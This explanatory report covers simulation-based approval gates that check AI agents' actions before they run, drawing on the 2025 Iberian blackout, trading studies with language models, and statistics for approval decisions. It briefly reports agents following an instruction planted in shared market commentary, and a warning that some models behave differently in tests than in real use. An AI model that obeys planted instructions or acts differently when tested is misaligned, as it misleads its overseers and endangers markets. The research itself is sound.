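Human operators already use similar checks. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, says that control rooms typically have tools that simulate possible failures automatically every five or ten minutes, or whenever an operator or an event triggers them. Many of these tools mainly check line flows and voltages in the transmission network, the high-voltage part of the grid. Such tools are poorly suited to predicting a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

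### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind because the cascade spread through excessively high voltage. The 49-member panel found no single cause.

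Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). It produces a nearly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up.

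The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power and voltage started to swing rhythmically. One of these oscillations began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, and another began at 12:19 and lasted about three. The operators responded with measures the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed in advance. They reconnected ten 400-kilovolt (kV) lines and cut exports to France. They also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage. The oscillations stopped, but all three measures tended to raise the voltage.

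Just after 12:32, the voltage began to climb quickly. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025, updated after the final report) works through the effect. Large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. At a typical ratio of 0.2, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

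Several conventional power stations that should have held the voltage down absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
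| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants and caused more of them to disconnect. The Granada transformer alone had been absorbing 165 megavars. Frequency fell as generation was lost, so automatic systems cut off users, which is the standard defence against a shortage of generation. But this reduced the load on the lines and pushed the voltage even higher.

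### What a gate based on line loading would have said

A gate that used the DC approximation would almost certainly have allowed the operators' actions, because reconnecting lines and cutting exports reduced the average load on Spain's lines and so made the grid safer by that measure.

The three-line example shows why this is misleading. If an operator connects a fourth equal line, the load on each falls from 40 MW to 30 MW. The N-1 result also improves, because each remaining line would carry 40 MW after one failure instead of 60 MW. But four lines produce a third more reactive power than three. They also absorb a quarter less, because the amount absorbed is proportional to the square of the current (4 × 30² compared with 3 × 40²). Both changes raise the voltage, but a DC model leaves them out.

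A better gate would not necessarily have refused these actions, because the operators were trying to stop dangerous oscillations. ENTSO-E says that the measures worked and left the voltage within its permitted range. For a fair comparison, the gate's simulation without the actions would have had to let the oscillations continue. The gate might have been most useful if it had allowed the actions on condition that something else absorbed the extra reactive power. The operators did request another gas-fired plant for voltage control, but it needed an hour and a half to start. EPRI points out that the public reports do not explain why nobody used hydroelectric plants, which start faster. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and had an interest in how it judged the operator's decisions.

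Even with the full AC equations, a gate that compared the voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer with the limit would have reported no problem. That voltage was only 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, and Spain allows up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid. The transformer's protection measured the voltage on the other side, where it was higher relative to normal. Red Eléctrica considers the disconnection improper because the voltage at the grid connection was within limits, but a simulator has to predict what relays will do, including those with the wrong settings.

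A steady-state AC model can also underestimate the voltage rise. According to Albustami and Taha, the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the expert panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of that increase.

Even a dynamic simulator could have missed the cascade. Song and colleagues' original version of COSMIC has five types of relay, which respond to overloaded or faulty lines, low voltage and low frequency. None of them disconnects a generator when its voltage is too high. The simulator that Dai and colleagues used focuses on frequency and doesn't model voltage instability, though this could be added. Both simulators were built for the kinds of cascade that had caused earlier blackouts.

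Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout went far beyond the N-1 standard, and lists failures numbered up to N-12. That count is questionable as a description of the cascade, because many of the later disconnections were consequences of earlier ones, and the N-1 test is meant to check that one loss does not lead to the next. The grid did not recover after the Granada transformer disconnected, but the voltage was already rising and other plants might have disconnected anyway.

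EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace tools that run every five or ten minutes, and it counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. The plan for the day was also out of date. The operator had simulated the voltage the day before and chosen which generators should control it, but one of the two chosen in the south-west became unavailable that night and nobody replaced it.

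### Simulating the voltage at the relays

Albustami and Taha propose a check for this kind of cascade. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator switching a line, it estimates the voltage at every plant's relay over the next second or two. It then predicts which plants would disconnect and which further disconnections they would cause.

A simulation tested this idea by reproducing the blackout's mechanism on an artificial 2,000-bus grid with many plants close to their voltage limit. When wind and solar output fell by 708 MW over 48 seconds, the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds. Four seconds later, the affected area had separated from the rest of the grid, and it then collapsed. In a run where the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them disconnected.

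Albustami and Taha's simulation only partly matches the Spanish blackout. The simulated voltage rose more slowly than the real one, and a different plant disconnected first. The simulation supports the panel's account of how the cascade spread, but it is not an independent prediction of the blackout because they set up the grid to resemble Spanish conditions.

They then ran their check on 74 events in the same grid, starting from its state before the fall in output. Detailed simulations, which they treated as the correct answer, showed that 33 of the events would cause further plants to disconnect. The check flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless events, and cleared 25. The other five were too close to the limit or had no complete simulation to compare with. The check took under four minutes on one processor core, compared with more than an hour for the detailed simulations.

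In another of their runs, they started the most exposed plant 1% below the voltage at which its relay would begin to act, then connected two lines, cut exports and slightly reduced the output of wind and solar plants. No plant disconnected, so a gate that checked only for disconnections would have approved every action. But the plant's voltage ended less than a millionth below its limit, and almost any further disturbance could have triggered its relay. A gate that judges actions separately could miss this, so a gate for voltage should measure how much margin each action uses up and keep a running total.

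Such a gate needs data that operators often lack. Of 185 events across four other test grids, the check cleared 110 as safe when it had voltage measurements from inside the plants, allowing for small measurement errors. With measurements from the transmission network alone, it cleared none, because the uncertainty about the voltage at the relays was larger than the remaining margin. To rely on a check like this, Spain's operator would need the relay settings and live voltages of plants owned by many companies.

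North Macedonia lost power in May 2025, soon after the Iberian blackout. Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E's investigation found that overvoltage was the cause there too.

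## What can a simulation show about many trading agents acting at once?

A trading firm's gate can approve a sale that is harmless alone but harmful when other firms sell for the same reason. Suppose a trader holds £100 million of shares, paid for with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of debt, and always keeps its holdings at ten times its own money. If the price falls 2%, the shares are worth £98 million. The trader still owes £90 million, so only £8 million of its own money is left. Ten times that is £80 million, so it has to sell £18 million of shares.

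Suppose also that every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, which is simpler than the square-root law for single orders. The trader's sale then lowers the price by 0.09%, and a gate with a 1% limit allows it. But if ten traders have the same rule and the same debt, they sell £180 million in total and the price falls by 0.9%. That fall makes each of them sell about £6.5 million more, which lowers the price by a further 0.32%, and the selling continues in smaller and smaller rounds.

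| Traders with this rule | Fall caused by the first round of sales | Total fall caused by all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.9% | about 1.4% |
| 25 | 2.25% | about 7% |

With 23 or more traders, the first round of sales lowers the price by more than the 2% drop that triggered them. Yet each firm's gate correctly predicts that that firm's sale will lower the price by 0.09%.

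A firm could add a cascade scenario in which other traders sell too, but it doesn't know how many similar ones there are or how much they have borrowed. Refusing the sale isn't safe either, because the trader would be left holding 12 times its own money just as prices are falling. The simulation is more useful earlier, when the firm decides how much the trader may borrow. If the trader had £20 million of its own money and kept its holdings at five times that, the same 2% fall would make it sell only £8 million.

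### Do language models copy other traders?

The traders in this example sell together because they react to the same price with the same rule, not because they copy one another. Economists usually reserve the word "herding" for cases where traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd.

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd in this narrow sense. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, with AI agents in place of the original 32 professionals from financial institutions in London.

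The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Its price starts at 50, and a market maker adjusts it after each trade. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see all earlier trades. The trader states in advance what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader herds if it would buy in both cases when most earlier trades were purchases, or sell in both cases when most were sales.

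If the market maker knows that there is news about the asset, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and traders do best to follow their own signals. In a harder version, the market maker thinks news is unlikely and adjusts the price too slowly. The traders know that there is news, so a series of purchases can tell them more than their own signal does, and herding can be profitable. The results for this version were:

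| | Professionals | Language models | Language models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | about 6% | 0% | 47% |

Most of the remaining decisions were to trade on one signal and do nothing on the other, or not to trade at all. The language-model figures are averages over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, all of which are now old.

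The models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which is correct only if one ignores the earlier trades. With those trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was better after either signal. When Hansen and Lee added an instruction on when herding was profitable, the average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

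A firm that deploys an agent will try to make it profitable, so the version with instructions may be the better guide to real trading. But that version relied on knowing the right answer in advance, which no firm does. Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets. When agents herded only when that was profitable, the price usually reached the true value faster, but in a few runs it settled on the wrong value because the first traders had received wrong signals.

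### Will AI investors run on a fund?

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied a situation where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. The researchers, from the European Central Bank, Stanford, the Bundesbank and the University of Naples, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

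2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ (theta) measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others withdraw, and 0.79 if 29 do. An investor who expects a run should therefore join it, even though everyone would be better off staying. Below θ = 0.5, withdrawing is always the better choice, and above 0.77, staying is.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and played 500,000 rounds. They then added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing to those who stayed, but kept the average payout the same. With this risk, the Q-learning investors withdrew even from strong funds, up to a θ of roughly 0.85. Each default lowered the value they had learned for staying, and because they experimented less over time, they rarely discovered that staying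 paid better on average.

The other kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Default risk barely affected it. But between 0.5 and 0.77, where both a run and no run are consistent outcomes, 30 copies with identical instructions did not all take the same action. In their written reasoning, some assumed the others would stay, and some assumed a run or prepared for the worst.

The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all then followed the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the estimate fell below a cut-off. Their decisions still differed near the cut-off, but only because their estimates differed.

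### When every agent reads the same wrong information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. It measures how much each model would buy or sell, subtracts the part explained by the gap between the price and the asset's fair value, and compares what remains. The remainders were more similar for pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests. Whether the same company had made both models had no clear effect on similarity.

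If N models have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ (rho), the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as more models join the market. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel only about half of the variance. The link with ability is less certain, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and each model appeared in six pairs.

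The team then put language-model agents into a simulated market with one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had an accurate estimate of the fair value, the price followed that value more closely as the agents' share of the market grew. In another test, all the agents read the same commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market with only these agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

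The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the agents followed instructions. But it still shows a danger that a test of one agent would understate. A single misled trader loses money to better-informed traders, whose trades help correct the price, and a market full of misled traders has nobody to make those trades.

### Why the experiments point in different directions

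| Experiment | What the agents knew | What happened | Implication for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee, without advice on herding | Different private signals | No herding | Fewer bubbles |
| Hansen and Lee, with advice on herding | Private signals and when herding pays | Frequent herding | Faster price corrections, with occasional large errors |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | The strength of the fund, which might default | Runs on sound funds | More runs |
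| Anand and colleagues, language model | The strength of the fund | Identical copies split | Outcomes that are hard to predict |
| Ross and colleagues, accurate estimate | The same correct estimate | Prices close to fair value | More accurate prices |
| Ross and colleagues, misleading commentary | The same wrong commentary | Large pricing errors | Market-wide mistakes |

Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the result with misleading commentary, though the first seems reassuring and the second alarming. Agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistake if they read the same news. Hansen and Lee gave their agents separate signals, which rules out this kind of shared mistake. They acknowledge that the signals could become more alike if firms use AI to decide whether news is good or bad.

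The main question is therefore how much deployed agents rely on the same information, which none of these experiments measured. The practical lesson for a firm is to simulate a scenario in which a source that many traders use is wrong.

### Selling into a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) is the closest study to the borrowing example. Wang and Saxena asked three language models what they would do with a shareholding in various situations, then used the answers as rules for hundreds of simulated traders. Two of the models sold when prices fell, and the third did not.

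The researchers then simulated a crash about as large as the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. These are the results with 400 agents that followed the decisions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, one of the models that sold on falling prices:

| Set-up | Deepest average fall |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents | 17.3% |
| 400 agents that decide every minute | 35.9% |
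| 400 agents, each on its own cycle of one to ten minutes | 13.3% |
| 400 agents, using a mix of the three models | 12.8% |
| 400 agents that split each sale into four orders | 11.2% |
| 400 agents, with the trading pause that US exchanges use | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, with automatic halts and loss limits outside the model | within 1 point of 9.2% |

Slower and less synchronised trading helped because the market had time to absorb some of the sales before the next agents decided. Mixing the models helped because a third of the agents then did not sell in response to falling prices.

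The design of the loss limit mattered even more. A stop-loss, a common kind, sells a holding once it has lost a set amount. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit. The limits that worked halted the agent's trading without selling its shares. A firm that tested a stop-loss on its own agent would probably approve it, since selling early limits the loss when few others are doing the same.

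### Project Logos

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted. She said the financial stability question is now whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour, as well as whether firms use models well.

The Bank of England is studying this with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market, announced on 4 June 2026, in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project will compare them under controlled conditions with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out how the models interpret information and divide money between investments, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

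Fixed-rule managers are a useful comparison because they can also sell together, as the borrowing example shows. Without them, the central banks couldn't tell how much of any joint selling came from the language models and how much from the design of the market.

The BIS project page lists Logos as ongoing and gives no results. Breeden said the work can also explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. An agent might accept a slightly lower profit to avoid selling into a falling market. The borrowing example suggests why a firm might not choose this by itself. If only one trader in ten holds back, that trader keeps a riskier position and the price falls almost as far.

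### An exercise with real firms

The Bank of England has already examined joint behaviour without AI agents, by asking firms what they would do in a crisis. Its system-wide exploratory scenario examined how the actions of many firms could make the crisis worse, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Finds Non-Bank Financial Firms Pose Wider Risks* (2024) explains. An ordinary stress test instead looks at how each firm's finances would hold up.

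About 50 firms took part, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024). They included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The scenario began with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension. Yields on UK government and corporate bonds jumped, meaning the bonds lost value, and a hedge fund defaulted. Over several rounds, the firms learned of one another's actions and could respond.

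The exercise showed considerable resilience, but firms other than banks overestimated how much cash they could obtain in a crisis. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* notes that this mistake could have amplified the shock under different conditions.

Testing one firm alone would probably not reveal that its plans conflict with another firm's. Suppose a pension fund plans to borrow £100 million from its bank in a crisis, but the bank plans to lend it only £60 million. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that the fund will be £40 million short and may have to sell bonds into a falling market. Lee Foulger of the Bank of England made the general point in a speech, *The SWES* (2024), that behaviour rational for each participant can combine to create risk.

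The exercise ran from June 2023 to November 2024, which is far too long for a check on individual trades. Its results can still improve such checks, for example by showing which assumptions about borrowing and other firms' sales are too optimistic. The Bank began a second exercise in December 2025 on private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges.

### Do laboratory agents resemble deployed ones?

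The main objection to all the AI experiments is that a deployed agent may behave differently. It has different instructions and data and a newer model, and it trades against people and programs that no simulator copies exactly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on language-model traders, describes simulations with many agents as a way to generate hypotheses and says that studies of the agents' combined market impact at scale are lacking.

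The experiments give reasons for concern because changing how information was presented sometimes changed the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the instructions, fewer language-model investors withdrew, although the payoffs were the same.

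Assumptions about the other traders matter at least as much. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of assumptions about how traders behave in the same simulated Bitcoin market. The market crashed in 17.6% of runs with one set and 0.8% with the other. A gate that refused any action with more than a 5% chance of a crash would therefore refuse an action under the first set and allow the same action under the second.

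*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simulated language-model traders only partly follow behavioural-finance theories when they switch trading styles. This is a serious problem for researchers who use language models to imitate human investors, but a smaller one if the traders being studied are themselves language models.

A simulator can be wrong about the size of a crash and still rank designs correctly, which is the best reply to the objection. Wang and Saxena's results support this. With 400 agents, the average fall was 8.6% when they doubled the number of value traders, who buy when shares look cheap, and 31.6% when they halved it, so the size of the fall means little by itself. But in all 15 settings they tried, the agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and halts and loss limits outside the model kept the fall within 1.1 points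 of its size without agents.

Rankings are less dependable when the type of agent changes. In the fund experiment, noisy private estimates helped language models settle on a common rule, but made Q-learning investors withdraw more often than theory predicts. A central bank that tested only language models could therefore recommend a measure that makes other trading programs less stable. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use. Without such data, it is hard to know which simulation applies.

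Firms could reduce the mismatch by supplying their deployed agents, with their real instructions and tools, for a shared simulation. This is an advantage over the exercise with human decision-makers, who can only state what they expect to do. Some mismatch would remain because the rest of the market would still be simulated and, as Breeden noted, some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

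## How many runs and which scenarios does an approval decision need?

In the first section's example, the gate allowed the share sale if the largest harm in any scenario was at most 2%. The result of that rule depends on the number of simulations. The largest harm in 10,000 simulations is usually greater than the largest in 100, so a sale that passes with 100 could fail with 10,000. A rule that limits how often harm exceeds 2% avoids this problem.

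### The acceptance rule

A gate can allow an action if

P(loss > L) < p, with confidence c

L is the limit on the loss, p is the tolerance (how often the loss may exceed the limit), and c is the confidence. If L is 2%, p is one in 1,000 and c is 95%, an action whose loss exceeds 2% more often than one time in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The tolerance applies to a single action, so it should reflect how many actions the agent takes. At 10,000 actions a day, a tolerance of one in 1,000 permits up to ten losses above the limit every day.

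The estimated probability also depends on the mix of conditions in the runs. If 1% of the runs simulate a turbulent day, and the sale breaks the limit in those runs and no others, the estimate is 1%. That is far too low when the market is already turbulent, which is another reason to start each simulation from the current state.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The acceptance rule ignores how far a loss goes beyond the limit. Here are ten simulated price falls for each of two sales, in per cent and in order of size:

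| Sale | Simulated falls (%) | 80% value at risk | 80% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 9.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a chosen share of outcomes does not exceed. In both lists, eight of the ten falls are at most 0.8%, so the 80% VaR is 0.8%. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond VaR, and it is 1.1% for sale A and 5.0% for sale B. VaR does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the size of those losses, and it would still be 0.8% if the worst fall were 90%.

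*The market risk framework in brief* (Basel Committee, 2019) explains that expected shortfall replaces value at risk (VaR) in the Committee's standard for banks' own risk models because VaR captures extreme losses poorly.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate, though. With 1,000 runs, the 99% expected shortfall is the average of the ten worst, and one extra run with a 50% loss would raise it by nearly five percentage points. A gate could cap both the expected shortfall and how often the loss exceeds the limit.

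### The rule of three

If an action fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

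By this rule, 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes three million such runs. Dai and colleagues' dynamic grid simulator needed about 53 seconds to simulate each double failure. At that speed, 3,000 runs would take 44 hours on one desktop computer, and three million would take five years.

Requiring a perfect record also causes false alarms. Suppose an action fails once in 10,000 runs, ten times less often than a tolerance of one in 1,000 permits. A gate that requires 3,000 clean runs would still stop it about a quarter of the time. Longer tests that permit a failure or two give the same protection with fewer false alarms:

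| Runs | Failures permitted | Chance of stopping this safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 26% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 8% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 3% |

The number of runs has to be fixed before testing starts. If the gate starts with 3,000 runs and extends the test whenever a failure occurs, an action with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets three opportunities to pass. Its total chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

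*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule becomes too pessimistic when someone combines several of its bounds. Suppose a gate tests for ten kinds of failure, each in a separate set of 3,000 runs, and finds none. Adding the ten bounds gives a total failure rate of up to one in 100. But taken together, the ten sets support a total below one in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

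### Making rare failures appear sooner

Researchers have developed several ways to study rare failures with fewer runs.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a blackout requires two lines to fail together, and each fails independently with a probability of one in 1,000. Both fail in one run in a million. If the simulator raises each probability to one in ten, both fail in one run in 100. Each double failure then counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, because the simulator made it 10,000 times too common. In general,

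weight = real probability of the run / its probability in the altered simulator

The gate would need 10,000 altered runs to produce about 100 double failures, while an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, ran ten groups of 2,000 ordinary simulations on a 300-bus test grid and got widely different blackout probabilities from group to group. Few runs lost more than 800 MW of demand. Their own method, which applies the weights at each stage of a cascade, needed significantly fewer runs and gave steadier estimates.

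Guo and colleagues also found that, for rare events, importance sampling multiplies the number of runs needed by roughly the average weight of the harmful outcomes, which is 1/10,000 in the two-line example. If the altered simulator makes the real route to a blackout less common, the average weight exceeds 1 and the method needs more runs than ordinary simulation. A modeller therefore needs some idea of how the system fails before altering the simulator.

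The rule of three does not apply to weighted runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) suggests alternatives such as Hoeffding's inequality, which can give a stated level of confidence for weighted estimates.

Splitting keeps the real probabilities and uses more runs on cases that are already close to failure. For the traffic move, a simulator could set six levels of queue length, with the sixth representing lasting overload. It saves the state of every run that reaches the first level, starts new runs from those states, and repeats this at each level. If a run has a one in ten chance of reaching the first level, and the same chance of going from each level to the next, the probability of overload is one in a million. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per level, or 6,000 short runs in total, estimate this probability with a typical error of about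 23%. An ordinary simulation would need about 18 million runs to achieve the same error.

The ideal case assumes that all the saved states at a level are equally dangerous. But two regions with equally long queues may differ in danger if requests in one are about to time out. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses this by including timers in the measure of how close a run is to failure. The method's efficiency also depends strongly on the choice of levels, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). In *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020), the levels are amounts of electricity demand. The simulation starts with demand so high that shortages are common, then lowers it in steps to the actual amount.

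An adaptive search uses the result of each run to choose the next. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) applies one to power grids. The search starts with a large set of line failures that causes a blackout and tries random smaller subsets until it finds a small set that still causes a blackout. After many repetitions, it combines the sets it has found with the lines' failure probabilities to estimate the total risk. On a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid, this method was at least 100 times faster than ordinary random simulation and added no measurable bias. The results also suggested that halving the failure probability of three lines would cut the risk of cascading failure by 33%.

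The estimate still depends on the failure probabilities. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) notes that if lines fail independently, dangerous sets of three lines add little risk, although they far outnumber dangerous pairs. Suppose a grid has 1,000 dangerous pairs and 100,000 dangerous triples, and each line independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The total risk is then one in 1,000 from the pairs and one in 10,000 from the triples. If storms make each triple 100 times more likely to fail together, the triples' risk rises to one in 100, ten times that of the pairs.

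Some searches look for individual failures without estimating how likely they are. A failure found this way can justify refusing an action, but finding none doesn't justify approving it, because the search may have covered only a small part of what can go wrong.

### Why more runs do not close the reality gap

Running four times as many simulations halves the sampling error, the part of the error that comes from chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption that every run shares. On the turbulent day, for example, the million-share sale passes a 1% limit only with the lowest estimate of Y, the constant in the square-root law. If that estimate is too low, even ten million runs will underestimate the sale's effect on the price.

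A small chance that the simulator is faulty can outweigh any number of clean runs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that hides the harm of one action in ten. This adds a one in 1,000 chance that any given action is harmful and the gate doesn't detect it. Three million clean runs therefore can't support a claim that the live system's risk of undetected harm is one in a million per action. The computing time would be better used on a second simulator with different assumptions. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) found that even programs that replay past prices can give materially different results for the same trading strategy.

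Comparison with the live system can measure the gap, but live data accumulate slowly. Banks have a standard procedure for this. Each day, their model forecasts a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count the exceptions over about a year. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* gives the error rates for 250 days:

| Reject the model after | Rejects an accurate model | Accepts a model with exceptions on 2% of days | Accepts a model with exceptions on 3% of days |
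|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 10 or more | below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A year of daily data cannot reliably distinguish an accurate model from one that understates the frequency of large losses by half. The Basel Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both the risk of rejecting an accurate model and the risk of accepting an inaccurate one low, so it uses three zones. The zones depend on the number of exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the model's estimate. Up to four exceptions count as green and ten or more as red. For five to nine, supervisors ask for more information before they act, much as an approval gate escalates doubtful actions.

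### Historical, hypothetical and machine-generated scenarios

More runs also cannot make up for a missing scenario. Under the Basel Committee's standard, banks should combine several kinds of scenario. They can test their current holdings against past crises, such as the 1987 stock market crash, including the falls in both prices and liquidity. They can also push volatilities and correlations to the extremes of their historical range. In some crises, correlations came close to 1 or −1 for several days, which can make a plan fail if it relies on one investment rising when another falls. Each bank should also design the scenarios that would hurt its own portfolio most.

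| Kind of scenario | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The share sale during the Flash Crash of 2010 | Failures that have never happened, and changes in the system since then |
| Hypothetical | Volatility triples and half of the market makers leave | Combinations that nobody thought of, and how likely the scenario is |
| Machine-generated | A language model proposes a chain of link and router failures | Dependencies missing from the model's data, and assurance that the chain could happen |

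Historical scenarios can miss new kinds of failure, such as the Iberian blackout, which was the first large blackout to spread through excessively high voltage. An engineer could have written a hypothetical scenario for it, but only after thinking of high voltage as a possible cause.

Machine-generated scenarios could help testers find more kinds of failure. In *Adversarial Network Imagination*, Sriram, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a map of which parts of a telecoms network depend on which others. The model proposed chains of failures, a digital twin simulated their effects, and the model used the results to make its next proposals. Sriram and colleagues report more varied and complex failures than they got from replaying past incidents or setting faults by hand. Without the map, the scenarios were much less realistic. The comparison was mostly qualitative, and scenarios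 can be varied without resembling future failures.

Artificial price histories have a similar weakness. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, warn that the program that generates them can fit its training data too closely or omit important features of real prices.

A gate should treat hand-picked scenarios differently from random runs. Nobody knows how often half of the market makers will leave, so running 3,000 such scenarios can't establish a rate of one in 1,000. One sensible design applies the acceptance rule to random runs and also requires the action to pass every scenario on a short hand-picked list. The list can have a looser limit, such as a 5% fall instead of 2%, because its scenarios are deliberately severe.

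### What the errors cost

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A gate catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Each day it stops nine harmful actions, misses one, and stops about 500 harmless ones, so only about one in 57 stopped actions is harmful. If a person needs five minutes to review each stopped action, the reviews take about 42 hours a day.

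Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. If a missed harmful action costs £1 million and a false alarm costs £500, the daily cost is about £1.25 million with the gate and £10 million without it. A stricter gate that catches 95% of harmful actions but stops 15% of harmless ones would cost about the same, because it halves the cost of missed harm but triples the cost of false alarms. If a missed action cost £10 million, the stricter gate would clearly be better. The GuardedAct experiments, described in the next section, measured this trade-off.

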